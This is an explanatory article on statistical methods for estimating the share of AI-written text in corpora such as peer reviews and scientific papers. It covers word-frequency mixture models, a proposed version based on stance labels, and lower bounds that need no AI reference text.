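# Estimating the share of AI-written text from stance labels instead of word frequencies

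## How the AI share of a corpus is estimated from word frequencies

The AI share of a corpus, usually written α, is the fraction of its documents or sentences that a large language model wrote or substantially rewrote. Large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, are programs that learn to produce text from enormous quantities of it. ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, and reports of its prose in scientific papers and peer reviews soon followed. Since 2024, researchers have estimated α by comparing word frequencies. They count how often certain words occur in text that people wrote and in text that a model wrote, then find the mix of the two that best matches a target corpus of unknown origin.

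The same arithmetic could use any feature that occurs at different rates in human and AI text, not only words. One candidate is a document's stance, meaning whether it argues for a proposition, against it, or neither. No published study appears to have fitted the method to stance labels, so the case for doing so rests on general statistical theory and on evidence that researchers gathered for other purposes. The word version comes first here because the stance version would share most of its method, including its weaknesses.

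### Why researchers estimate a share without judging each text

Running a detector on every text and counting the positives gives a poor estimate of AI use, because detectors make too many errors and the errors do not cancel out. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, mixed human and AI-written peer reviews in known proportions and ran four detectors on the sentences. RADAR classed more than 99% of them as AI-generated whether the true share was zero or 25%. Deepfake Text Detect never classed more than 0.3% as AI-generated. Fast-DetectGPT's figure rose only from 11.3% to 12.1% over the same range. The best of the four was a classifier that the researchers had trained on the same reviews, starting from the small language model BERT. Its figure rose with the true share, but reached only 18.8% when the true share was 25%.

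Detectors also make more errors on writing by non-native English speakers. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026) reports that seven widely used detectors misclassified more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers, but almost none of the essays by American eighth-graders. Researchers can't rely on writers to disclose their use of language models either. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues) found that two of 200 randomly chosen computer science papers from February 2024 disclosed using a language model in the writing. *Mapping the Increasing Use of LLMs in Scientific Papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had estimated that a model substantially modified 17.5% of the sentences in computer science abstracts from the same month.

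Estimating the AI-written share of a corpus is easier than determining whether any one text is AI-written, because it requires only that human and AI writing differ on average by a previously measured amount. It also doesn't require accusing any individual of using AI, which matters with anonymous material such as peer reviews.

### The estimator step by step

The method starts from a simple picture of the target corpus. Let P(x) be the probability that a human writer produces the sentence x, and Q(x) the probability that a model produces it. If a fraction α of the sentences comes from the model, then a sentence drawn at random from the corpus is x with probability

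(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x).

Statisticians call this a mixture. P is the human reference distribution and Q is the AI reference distribution. Once both are known, α is the only unknown.

Getting them in hand takes a drastic simplification. Almost every sentence in a corpus occurs once, so nobody can estimate the probability of a whole sentence by counting. Liang and colleagues therefore reduced each sentence to a checklist of which words from a fixed vocabulary it contains. They ignored word order and repetition. In the main analysis the vocabulary was all adjectives, minus technical terms that authors had listed as keywords for their papers, because adjectives gave more stable results than adverbs, verbs or nouns. For each word t, p(t) is the share of human sentences that contain it and q(t) the share of AI sentences that contain it. The probability of a sentence is then a product over the whole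 vocabulary:

P(x) = [product of p(t) over the words present] × [product of 1 − p(t) over the words absent],

and likewise for Q(x) with q(t). The absent words count too. A sentence without "meticulous" is slightly more probable under the human distribution, since models use the word so often.

Multiplying in this way assumes that words occur independently within a sentence. *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use* (2026), a recent application to scientific abstracts, states this assumption explicitly. The assumption is false, because real words cluster. Liang and colleagues list it among their sources of error and use tests on real text to show that the resulting error is small. Rare words cause a more practical problem. If a word never occurs in the AI reference text, q(t) is zero, and a single appearance would rule out an AI origin. The 2026 paper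 avoids this by adding half an occurrence to every count and keeping only the 14,655 words that appear in at least five human and three AI sentences.

Human reference text is easy to find because anything written before ChatGPT will do. For their study of peer reviews, Liang and colleagues used about 40,000 reviews that the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, received from 2018 to 2022. To produce the AI reference text, they gave GPT-4 the text of a paper and asked it to write a review in the conference's format, with a summary of the paper, its strengths and weaknesses, and a summary of the review. They used the June 2023 version of GPT-4 because reviewers had access to that version at the time. Researchers disagree about whether text generated from a researcher's prompt resembles what people get from a model in practice, and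 some do without an AI reference corpus for that reason.

The last step is maximum likelihood. For any candidate α, the mixture formula gives a probability for every sentence in the target corpus. Taking logarithms and adding them up gives the log-likelihood,

L(α) = Σ log[(1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ)],

and the estimate is the α between 0 and 1 that makes this sum largest. To attach an interval, researchers use the bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from the data with replacement, estimate α again, and repeat the exercise many times (30,000 times in the reviews study). The range that holds the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

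### A two-word example

Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, with invented frequencies. "Meticulous" occurs in 2% of human sentences and 20% of AI sentences. "Unclear" occurs in 10% of human sentences and 5% of AI sentences. The product formula gives the probability of each of the four checklists. For "meticulous" without "unclear", it is 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018 under the human distribution and 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19 under the AI distribution. The fourth column below shows the expected number of sentences with each checklist in a target corpus of 10,000 sentences, 10% of them AI-written. The last column shows the probability that such a sentence is AI-written.

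| Words in the sentence | Human (P) | AI (Q) | Expected count at α = 10% | Chance of AI origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "meticulous" only | 1.8% | 19.0% | 352 | 54% |
| "unclear" only | 9.8% | 4.0% | 922 | 4% |
| both | 0.2% | 1.0% | 28 | 36% |
| neither | 88.2% | 76.0% | 8,698 | 9% |

With these counts, the log-likelihood is −4,821.9 at α = 0, −4,753.8 at α = 10% and −4,789.5 at α = 20%. It peaks at 10% because the counts match the 10% mixture exactly. In a real sample of 10,000 sentences, the estimate would typically be off by about one percentage point, and a 95% interval would run from roughly 8% to 12%.

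The last column shows why estimating the AI share of a corpus is easier than classifying a single sentence. Even the most suspicious kind of sentence is about as likely to be human-written as AI-written, so a detector using only these two words would be nearly useless. The estimated share is still accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

Liang and colleagues also proved a bound on the error, which holds if P and Q are exactly right and every possible sentence is at least somewhat more probable under one than under the other. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of sentences and grows as P and Q become more similar. It is very loose (in the two-word example it is too wide to exclude any value of α), but the error does depend on the gap between P and Q, and this matters a great deal for any feature coarser than words.

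### Tests on reviews with a known AI share

The true AI share of a real corpus is unknown, so Liang and colleagues tested the estimator on corpora they built themselves. They mixed AI-written reviews, in fixed proportions from zero to 25%, with pre-ChatGPT reviews they had not used for fitting, then compared the estimate with the true share. They did this for ICLR 2023 and for two conferences whose reviews they had not used for fitting at all: NeurIPS, another large machine-learning meeting, and the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL).

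| True AI share | ICLR 2023 | NeurIPS 2022 | CoRL 2022 | BERT classifier, ICLR 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 6.2% | 6.6% | 6.8% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 11.0% | 10.9% | 8.0% |
| 15% | 14.7% | 15.4% | 15.0% | 11.6% |
| 20% | 19.0% | 19.8% | 19.1% | 15.3% |
| 25% | 23.3% | 24.1% | 23.2% | 18.8% |

The error stayed under 1.8 percentage points on ICLR 2023 and did not exceed 2.4 points on CoRL 2022. These are good results, but the estimates are too high when the true share is low and too low when it is high, with the crossover somewhere in the teens. The bootstrap intervals do not reflect this bias. For ICLR 2023 with no AI text, the estimate was 1.6% with an interval of plus or minus 0.1 points, which excludes the true value. The intervals account for sampling variation but not for slight errors in P or Q.

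The size of the error depends on the reference text. When Liang and colleagues changed the prompt for the AI-written test reviews, the estimate for an ICLR corpus with a true AI share of 25% fell from 23.3% to 22.2%. When they built the AI reference distribution from reviews by GPT-3.5, an older model, and tested it on reviews by GPT-4, they estimated a true share of 10% as 14.7%. With reference text from Anthropic's Claude 2.1, they estimated a 4.2% AI share for an ICLR corpus that contained no AI text. The method can tolerate some mismatch between the reference model and the model in use, but the mismatch makes its estimates less accurate.

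The researchers ran two further tests to see which uses of AI raise α. The estimator should ignore proofreading, because a reviewer who asks ChatGPT to correct the grammar has still written the review. When the researchers had ChatGPT proofread human reviews, the estimate rose only from 1.5% to 2.2% for ICLR 2023 and from 2.3% to 3.0% for CoRL 2022. The other test imitated a reviewer who jots down the main points and has a model write them up. The researchers had a language model compress human reviews into outlines and expand the outlines into full reviews, which they then mixed with untouched ones. The estimator responded to these almost as strongly as to reviews that GPT-4 had written from scratch. On ICLR 2023, it estimated 10.6% when the true share was 10%, and 22.7% when the true share was 25%. A high α is therefore equally consistent with reviewers who let a model do the reviewing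 and with reviewers who formed their own judgement and had a model phrase it.

### What the estimator found in reviews

The estimator put the AI share of sentences in reviews written after ChatGPT's release at 10.6% for ICLR 2024, up from 1.6% the year before. The estimate rose from 1.9% to 9.1% for NeurIPS and from 2.4% to 6.5% for CoRL. EMNLP, a language processing conference with no earlier reviews to compare, had the highest estimate at 16.9%. The estimate for the *Nature* family of journals rose only slightly, from 1.0% to 1.6%. If the estimator's errors here are similar to those in the validation table, the true share is about 10% for ICLR and slightly less than 5% for CoRL.

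The change in single words was visible without any model. Liang and colleagues found that "meticulous" had become 34.7 times as likely to occur in a sentence of an ICLR review, "intricate" 11.2 times and "commendable" 9.8 times. The estimated share was also higher where one would expect hurried work. At ICLR 2024, it was 11.3% for reviews submitted within three days of the deadline and 8.8% for earlier ones. It was 13.3% among reviewers who never replied to the authors and 3.6% among those who replied four times or more. These are correlations, but they would be hard to explain if the estimator were picking up noise.

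The exact level is less reliable than the rise. The EMNLP estimate is 16.9% using adjectives, 11.7% using adverbs, 20.6% using verbs and 25.5% using nouns. At the conferences with earlier data, all four versions rise sharply after ChatGPT's release. The researchers preferred adjectives because they performed best in validation, which is a sensible reason, but the spread across the four estimates is many times wider than the half-point interval on any one of them. The estimate therefore depends on which features of a text are counted, and the same will be true of labels.

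### From reviews to papers

The AI reference corpus was harder to build for scientific papers than for reviews, because a model can review a paper it has been shown but will invent results if asked to write one from only a title. To avoid this, Liang and colleagues took a paragraph from a paper that predates ChatGPT, had a model summarise it as a bullet-point outline, and then had the model write a full paragraph from the outline. The result approximates the original passage, with nearly the same points in a model's words. In the first version of the study, they used GPT-3.5 because it was free and therefore widely used.

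Liang and colleagues also used the full vocabulary instead of only adjectives, which removed one arbitrary choice and gave narrower intervals. The reference distributions came from 2020 papers and the test papers from January to November 2022, so topics and style had at least a year to drift. They report errors under 3.5 percentage points across fields and across true shares from zero to 25%. Proofreading by a model added about one point.

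The study covered 1,121,912 papers and preprints from January 2020 to September 2024. By the end of that period, the estimated AI share in computer science was 22.5% for abstracts (interval 21.7% to 23.3%) and 19.6% for introductions. Electrical engineering abstracts followed at 18.0%, while mathematics was at 7.7% and the *Nature* journals at 8.9%. For November 2022, before ChatGPT was available, the estimator gave 2.4% for computer science abstracts and 3.4% for the *Nature* journals. These earlier estimates indicate how large the method's false positives can be, so a figure of 2% or 3% is compatible with no AI use, and about a tenth of the 22.5% may be an artefact.

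These shares describe reviews from 2023 and papers up to September 2024, written with the models of that time. Later estimates are much higher, as the title of *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) indicates. The estimator is still in use. Liang extended it to consumer complaints, job postings and press releases from companies and the United Nations. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applied it to abstracts of US federal research grants, with abstracts from 2021 as the human reference and GPT-3.5 rewrites of them as the AI reference, and found a sharp rise in the estimated AI share from 2023. It also estimated α for each grant separately by treating one document as a small corpus of sentences, and *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026)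 did the same for single papers. Estimating α for a single document is harder, since an abstract may have only a handful of sentences.

Studies also reuse reference distributions from earlier work, sometimes on a different kind of text. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) applied published word frequencies from computer science abstracts to peer reviews as well as to papers. Human writing also varies between groups, and with a pooled reference, that variation can be counted as AI use. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) therefore estimates shares both with a pooled reference and with a separate reference for each country and field. It also tests both on publications from 2021, where any substantial AI share must be an error. A study with stance labels would need the same check, because human opinion differs between groups and years at least as much as human vocabulary does.

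### From words to stance labels

A stance label is a category for a text's position on a stated proposition, such as for, neutral or against. If the proposition is that a conference should accept a certain paper, a review that recommends rejection is labeled "against". A program called a stance classifier assigns the labels. It may be a model trained on examples that people labeled, or a general language model given the proposition, the text and an instruction to choose a label.

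The same mixture model could be used with one stance label per document instead of a long checklist of words. The human reference distribution would consist of three numbers, the shares of human texts that are for, neutral and against, and the AI reference distribution would consist of the same three shares for AI texts. The researcher would count the labels in the target corpus and again use maximum likelihood to find the α at which the blend of human and AI shares best fits the counts. This would remove the product formula and its assumption that words occur independently. It would also add a source of error, because a classifier can get a stance wrong, whereas checking whether a sentence contains "meticulous" is straightforward.

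The larger change concerns what counts as AI text. The two-stage procedure for papers aims to vary the wording of a passage while keeping its content fixed, which is ideal for counting words but would be close to useless for counting stances. A faithful rewrite of an argument against a proposition is still against it, so the stance shares in the AI corpus would be nearly equal to those in the human corpus. The same problem arises when a reviewer writes an outline and has a model expand it. The word-based estimator rightly detects the model's wording, but the verdict is the reviewer's own, so the stance labels would not reflect the model's involvement unless it shifted that verdict. An AI reference corpus for stance would therefore have to come from a procedure in which the model chooses or alters a position, and the resulting α would cover only AI use that resembles that procedure.

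## The case for replacing words with stance labels

A stance version of the estimator requires a reference corpus in which a model chose or altered the positions taken. Given such a corpus, the estimator can use stance labels in place of words, because labeling a text does not change who wrote it. If 10% of the texts in a corpus are AI-written, 10% of the labels belong to AI-written texts, whether the labels record stance, length or the first letter of the title. The method is the same for every feature, though some features would make the AI share easy to estimate and others would make it impossible.

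### The label likelihood

Let a fixed rule give every text one of several labels. Write pₖ for the share of human texts that receive label k, and qₖ for the share of AI texts that receive it. By the mixture formula, a text drawn at random from the target corpus carries label k with probability

(1 − α)pₖ + αqₖ.

The word-based estimator adds up one logarithm per sentence. With labels, every text that carries the same label contributes the same logarithm, so the sum shrinks to one term per label. If nₖ texts in the target corpus carry label k, the log-likelihood is

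L(α) = Σ nₖ log[(1 − α)pₖ + αqₖ],

where the sum runs over the labels. With the labels for, neutral and against, a corpus of a million texts comes down to three counts.

If there are only two labels, nobody needs to search for the maximum. Let p, q and r be the neutral shares of the human texts, the AI texts and the target corpus. The likelihood is highest where the mixture's neutral share equals the observed one, r = (1 − α)p + αq, and rearranging gives

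α = (r − p)/(q − p).

The estimate is how far the observed share lies from the human share toward the AI share, as a fraction of the distance between the human and AI shares. If the observed share falls outside that range, the formula gives a value below 0 or above 1, and the maximum-likelihood estimate is then 0 or 1, respectively. If the human and AI shares are equal, the estimate is undefined.

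Take an invented case in which 25% of human texts and 42% of AI texts are neutral, and the true AI share is 10%. In a corpus of 10,000 texts, the 9,000 human texts include 2,250 neutral ones and the 1,000 AI texts include 420. That makes 2,670 neutral texts, so r = 0.267 and

α = (0.267 − 0.25)/(0.42 − 0.25) = 0.017/0.17 = 0.10.

The log-likelihood is also higher at α = 10% (−5,802.5) than at 0 (−5,810.1) or 20% (−5,809.7). As with words, the estimate is accurate even though the labels are weak evidence about any single text. A neutral text has a 16% chance of being AI-written, and any other text has an 8% chance.

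### Why the labels can be crude

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) proved a version of this result for another purpose. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* deals with classifiers applied to data in which the categories have become more or less common. In its example, a program that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays flags 0.1% of patients for months and then 5% in January. The paper assumes that pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as before and has only become more common. The program then flags the same proportion of sick patients as before, and the same proportion of healthy ones, so the true rate of pneumonia can be calculated from the share of patients flagged and the program's known error rates. With two categories, this works even if the program is biased and inaccurate, as long as it flags sick patients at a different rate from healthy ones.

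The stance labels therefore don't need to be correct. If a classifier labels sarcastic attacks as neutral, p and q are the shares of texts it labels neutral. The formula still gives the right α as long as the same classifier labels the reference and target texts and makes the same mistakes on both.

Unlike the pneumonia program, a stance classifier doesn't guess the category whose share is being estimated, which here is authorship. The theory in *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (Ziegler and Czyż, 2023) covers this case because it allows any mapping from data to a set of labels. The mapping can be partly random, so a language model that doesn't always give the same text the same label would also qualify. Ziegler and Czyż prove that the label counts contain all the information the labels carry about the proportions. Applied to authorship, their condition for recovering the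 true proportions from unlimited data is that at least one label occurs at different rates in human and AI texts. They also note that replacing a text with a label loses information, and that a rule that gives every text the same label loses all of it.

Their model also has the practical advantage of treating the reference shares as estimates with their own errors. Unlike the word-based studies, it includes this uncertainty in the interval for the proportions.

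### More labels and more issues

A third label adds information and also makes it possible to check the fit. Suppose that 45% of human texts are for the proposition, 25% neutral and 30% against, while the AI shares are 43%, 42% and 15%. With a true AI share of 10%, the target corpus should be 44.8% for, 26.7% neutral and 28.5% against. Applying the two-label formula to each label in turn, against the other two combined, would give 10% every time. Now suppose the researcher finds these shares instead:

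| Label | Human (p) | AI (q) | Target (r) | α from this label alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | 45% | 43% | 46.0% | −50% |
| Neutral | 25% | 42% | 26.7% | 10% |
| Against | 30% | 15% | 27.3% | 18% |

The maximum likelihood estimate of α is 13.1%, with little weight on "for" because its share is nearly the same in human and AI texts. But no value of α reproduces all three shares. In a corpus of 10,000 texts, chance alone would produce a misfit this large only about one time in a hundred, so the researcher should suspect that the reference shares are wrong. With only two labels, the researcher couldn't detect such a misfit, because some α fits any r between p and q perfectly.

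Texts often take positions on several propositions. A public comment on a planned road might discuss its cost, route and noise. The obvious extension is to multiply the probabilities of a text's labels on each issue, as the word-based method does with words. Suppose a text addresses five issues, and on each one 25% of human texts and 42% of AI texts are neutral. Then 0.1% of human texts and 1.3% of AI texts are neutral on all five, and at a true AI share of 10%, such a text has a 60% chance of being AI-written, compared with 16% for a text that is neutral on a single issue.

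Multiplying the labels' probabilities assumes that a writer's positions on different issues are independent, which is probably less accurate for opinions than for words. People who dislike a road because of its cost tend to dislike the route as well. If each writer's position were the same on all five issues, the product would count the same evidence five times. Treating each combination of positions as its own label avoids the assumption, but three positions on five issues make 243 combinations, and the reference corpora must be large enough to measure the share of each.

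### Older methods for estimating proportions

Political scientists worked on the same estimation problem long before ChatGPT. In *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, Hopkins and King (2010) wanted to estimate the share of documents in each category of opinion, such as opinions about the US presidency. They argued that a method can classify a high percentage of documents correctly and still give badly biased proportions. For example, if 10 of 100 documents belong to a category and a classifier is right 90% of the time on both members and non-members, it correctly labels 9 of the 10 members but also mislabels 9 of the 90 non-members as members, giving an estimate of 18% when the true share is 10%.

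Jerzak, King and Strezhnev (2022) give a more extreme example in *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*. The rule "war never occurs" is right for more than 99% of pairs of countries and years, but it gives an estimate of zero for the share of wars.

Hopkins and King's solution, which became known as readme after the software, skips the classification of single documents. The researcher picks about 16 word stems and records which of them each document contains. Hand-coded documents show how often each combination of stems occurs within each category. The program then finds the category proportions that best reproduce the frequencies of those combinations in the target corpus, and averages the result over many random choices of stems. For two categories, Jerzak and colleagues write the estimator as a single formula. In the notation used for labels,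 it is

α = Σ(qₖ − pₖ)(rₖ − pₖ) / Σ(qₖ − pₖ)².

With two labels this reduces to (r − p)/(q − p). For the three-label table above, it gives 13.0%, almost the same as the maximum likelihood estimate.

Hopkins and King used words as evidence of unknown opinions. The stance version keeps their algebra but uses opinions as evidence of unknown authorship. Their success in measuring opinion is therefore a good reason to trust the arithmetic, but it does not show that a text's opinion reveals much about who wrote it.

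Jerzak and colleagues also worked out when direct estimation goes wrong, and their conditions are easily adapted to stance labels. One is a change in language between the hand-coded documents and the target corpus, which for stance becomes a change of opinion. If the neutral share among human writers has risen from 25% to 26% since the reference texts were written, the target corpus in the running example will be 27.6% neutral, and the estimated AI share will be 15.3% instead of 10%. The same one-point rise among AI texts would raise the estimate only to 10.6%, because they make up a tenth of the corpus. The human reference therefore needs much more care than the AI one when α is low.

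Estimates are also less accurate when the categories are similar, and more so when their proportions in the hand-coded set differ from those in the target. When the features are nearly uninformative, readme tends to return the proportions of the hand-coded set. If a stance study used equal numbers of human and AI reference texts but had few texts for each of 243 combinations, its estimate could drift towards 50% when the true AI share was 10%.

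Jerzak and colleagues' improved version of readme builds features that separate the categories well and discards hand-coded documents that resemble nothing in the target corpus. They tested it on 73 collections of emails, editorials, blog posts and social media posts. In their most realistic test, the total error across categories was on average 34.3%, or 8.6 percentage points, lower than readme's, and the new version beat the best ordinary classifier in 98.6% of the collections. A stance study could also discard reference texts, such as those about aspects of a proposal that nobody in the target corpus discusses. This wouldn't help if people were discussing the same things but had changed their minds.

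### Testing on mixtures of known share

The word-based estimator was validated on mixtures with a known AI share, and a label-based version could be tested the same way, but a few mixtures would not be enough. In *Tweet Sentiment Quantification*, Moreo and Sebastiani (2020) repeated a well-known comparison of methods for estimating the shares of positive, neutral and negative tweets. The original study had run each method once on each of 11 datasets. Moreo and Sebastiani point out that these methods estimate a property of a whole set of documents, so testing them on 11 sets is like testing a classifier on 11 documents. The shares in the training and test data were also likely to be similar, so a method that merely repeated the training shares would have done well. They instead drew many samples with the shares fixed in advance, including shares far from those in training. They ran 5,775 times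 as many experiments as the original study and got dramatically different results.

For stance labels, this suggests drawing many samples at each AI share, from zero upwards in steps of five percentage points, and reporting the average error separately from the scatter. The samples would have to be large. With the shares in the running example, an estimate from 300 texts, the sample size Jerzak and colleagues used, would typically be off by 15 percentage points, and an estimate from 10,000 texts by 2.6 points.

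The test texts should also differ from the reference texts. If both come from the same pool, p and q are right by construction, and the test checks little more than the arithmetic. A harder and more useful test would take the human texts from a later year and the AI texts from other prompts and models. Using texts from just before ChatGPT, as in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, would also test the method against real changes of opinion.

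### What labels could offer that words do not

People can lower a word-based estimate without using AI any less. Anyone who has heard that "meticulous" is a sign of ChatGPT can delete it or tell the model not to use it. Stance is harder to disguise because changing it means changing the text's argument, which few people would do just to hide their use of AI.

Several studies support the idea that AI use leaves traces beyond vocabulary. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026) used the rates of linguistic features to distinguish between student reports written before language models, expert writing and AI text, and classified 99.46% of the test documents correctly. *StoryScope* (2026) examined how stories are constructed, including their plots, characters' choices and handling of time, and ignored style. These features separated human from AI stories with a score of 93.2% on a measure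 that gives both classes equal weight. AI stories tended to explain their themes too much and follow a single tidy plot.

*Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025) comes closer to estimating shares. It compared the strength of the rhetoric in paper abstracts with the word-based AI share and found a correlation of 0.904 across groups of abstracts. In the abstracts of human-written papers, the estimated AI share stayed near zero however strong the rhetoric was, which suggests that the word-based estimator does not count forceful writing as AI writing. Rhetoric and vocabulary therefore seem to be separate signs of AI use that increased together as people adopted it. Stance could be another, though none of these studies measured it.

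Labels would also make it easier to compare languages. A list of telltale English adjectives is useless for Korean or Portuguese, and if each language has its own list, it is hard to tell whether a difference in α comes from AI use or from the words on the lists. "For", "neutral" and "against" mean the same in every language. Researchers would still need to measure the reference shares separately in each language, because speakers of different languages disagree on many topics and a model may not take the same positions in every language.

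The last reason to use stance labels is that opinions are often what people care about. An official reading public comments on a planned law may not mind if a model polished the prose, but would want to know if it had supplied the opinions. The word-based estimator can't distinguish these cases, but a stance-based one would respond mainly to the second.

This method works only if models and people take different positions, and there is some evidence that they do. *SocioBench* (2025) compared four models' answers with those of real respondents on ten questions from a sociological survey, including some with a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". People's answers clustered on a few options. The models' answers mostly clustered more heavily, especially Llama-3.3-70B's, but Qwen3-32B's were spread more evenly. These results suggest that p and q differ, but also that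 one set of AI shares may not work for every model. Picking a survey option is also a different task from writing an argument, so the results may not carry over.

### The nearest published attempts

No published study has applied the method to stance labels, so nobody has yet shown that it works well enough on real stance shares to be useful. A few studies come close in some respects.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, estimated an AI share from a yes/no label. They paid 168 people on Prolific, an online platform for research participants, to summarize scientific abstracts, and trained a classifier to recognize AI-written summaries. It flagged 33.3% of the summaries. After correcting for the classifier's error rates, they put the true share at 35.4%, with an interval from 27.8% to 43.0%. The correction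 amounts to the two-label formula, where p is the rate at which the classifier flags human summaries and q the rate at which it flags AI ones. However, their label came from a classifier trained to detect AI authorship, and so to make q − p as large as possible, whereas stance labels are not optimized for that difference.

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses labels that do express judgements. It presents a method for detecting workers who are paid to label data, such as by marking comments as toxic, but who copy a model's answers. There is no prose to examine, so the method uses only labels. Among questions to which a model gives the same answer, it measures how much more a worker agrees with other workers on each question than expected by chance. A worker who only copies the model scores about zero. The method did well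 against simulated cheats on two datasets of subjective judgements. It scores individual workers and doesn't estimate a share, but it uses information about which answer goes with which question, which overall label shares omit. A stance study in which many people respond to the same questions could use that information too.

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *DSIPA*, had a language model rewrite texts in a neutral tone and measured how much each text's sentiment, or emotional tone, changed. AI-written text changed less than human text, and the difference persisted when they paraphrased the texts. Supporters of stance labels hope for similar robustness. But the method classifies one text at a time, and sentiment is a poor substitute for stance. *Did AI get more negative recently?* (2022) compared its own stance scores for scientific papers with four sentiment tools and found correlations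 between 0.01 and 0.27. For example, a sentence that points out the limitations of earlier work takes a negative stance towards that work, but a sentiment tool may well label the sentence neutral.

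## The case for lower bounds without an AI reference corpus

The label formula requires q, the share of AI texts that carry each label, and researchers can only measure q by having a model write texts. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, consider this step unreliable. The AI reference text depends on a researcher's guess about which models people use and how they prompt them, and nobody has a representative sample of published AI text to check the guess against. Kobak and colleagues therefore use no AI reference text and can only get a lower bound on α instead of an estimate.

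### How much the prompt matters

Two studies that used prompted text reached very different estimates for nearly the same material. Geng and Trotta (2024), in *Is ChatGPT transforming academics' writing style?*, estimated the AI share of computer science abstracts at 35% in January 2024, while Liang and colleagues estimated it at 18% in February. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak compare the two results in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* and attribute the difference to the choice of prompts and models. Liang and colleagues had a model expand outlines into full paragraphs, whereas Geng and Trotta had one revise existing abstracts. A revised text may keep more of its human vocabulary, which would bring q closer to p and raise the estimate of α. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the prompt may not explain the whole gap.

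*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (Lee, 2026) provides a cleaner test because it keeps the target corpus and marker words the same while changing the prompt. Lee chose 47 words whose use had risen sharply. At least one of them appeared in 60.1% of Korean abstracts from 2026, compared with the 27.0% expected from the trend before ChatGPT. Lee then had three models produce abstracts in different ways and calculated the AI share each method implied.

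| Task given to the model | AI texts with a marker word (q) | Implied AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Write a full-length abstract from a title | 61–70% | 77–97% |
| Rewrite a draft | 40–48% | over 100% |
| Polish a finished abstract | 26–35% | over 100% or undefined |

An AI share over 100% is impossible, so Korean authors can't all have used models the way Lee did with the rewriting and polishing prompts. Even with the drafting prompt, the estimated share varies by 20 percentage points depending on the model.

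### Deriving the bound

The lower bound comes from the same mixture formula, r = (1 − α)p + αq, with p, q and r now standing for the shares of human, AI and target texts that contain a certain word. Nobody knows q, but it can't be more than 1. Replacing it with 1 gives r ≤ (1 − α)p + α. Subtracting p from both sides gives r − p ≤ α(1 − p), and therefore

α ≥ (r − p)/(1 − p).

This is the AI share that would explain the rise in the word's use if every AI text contained it. If only some AI texts contain it, the true share must be higher. Kobak and colleagues used the simpler bound r − p, which is also valid but always lower. Holzwarth and colleagues added the division by 1 − p.

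The only reference text needed is a baseline from before 2023. For the word "these", Holzwarth and colleagues fitted a straight line to the monthly share of biomedical abstracts that contained it from 2018 to 2022, and extended the line to December 2025. The line predicts 33%, but the observed share was 50%. Dividing the difference (0.17) by the predicted share of abstracts without the word (0.67) gives the bound, so at least 25% of the abstracts were AI-written or AI-edited. For Lee's 47 Korean words, the same formula gives a bound of 45%, which does not depend on which prompt one considers realistic.

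The bound can also be read as the proportional fall in the share of texts that lack the word. The share of abstracts without "these" was 50% instead of the expected 67%, a fall of a quarter.

The method depends on p being predictable, which it used to be for most words. Kobak and colleagues modeled their approach on studies of excess mortality, which compare deaths during the Covid pandemic with the number expected from earlier years. They examined 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. From 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its expected share by more than one percentage point. In 2024, "potential" exceeded its expected share by 5.2 points, "findings" by 4.1 and "crucial" by 3.7. The researchers identified 379 such words related to style rather than subject matter, two-thirds of them verbs.

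### Pooling many words

A single word gives a weak bound because most AI texts may not contain it. Counting the texts that contain at least one word from a long list can give a stronger bound. Suppose the true AI share is 10% and a word occurs in 2% of human texts and 20% of AI texts. The bound from this word is 1.8%. With ten such words, if they occur independently, at least one would appear in 18% of human texts and 89% of AI texts, and the bound would rise to 8.7%.

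Kobak and colleagues built two pools with no words in common, one of 291 rare words and one of ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "notably". The share of 2024 abstracts containing at least one word from the rare pool was 13.6 percentage points above expectation, and the share for the common pool was 13.4 points above. They averaged the two and concluded that a language model had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts.

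A pool can be useful even if it is common in human text, as long as almost every AI text contains something from it and a measurable share of human texts contain nothing from it. For a comparison between countries, Holzwarth and colleagues used 251 words, at least one of which occurred in 83% of full papers from 2022 and 95% by 2025. The share of papers with none of the words therefore fell from 17% to 5%, which gives a lower bound of 68%.

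When a pool is very common, a small error in p has a large effect on the estimate. When Lee applied the method to Korean abstracts, one pool was expected in 94% of human texts. A one-point error in that figure would move the estimate by 3.1 points, compared with 0.9 points for a pool expected in 69.5% of human texts.

### From a bound to an estimate of 89%

Holzwarth and colleagues applied the method to the full text of 1.19 million biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025. They sorted the 379 style words by frequency and formed pools of different sizes, starting with the rarest words. They calculated a lower bound for each pool, discarded pools with large standard errors, and took the highest remaining bound. For abstracts from December 2025, the 200 rarest words gave a bound of 11%, while the best pool gave 68%. For full papers from the same month, the best pool gave 89%.

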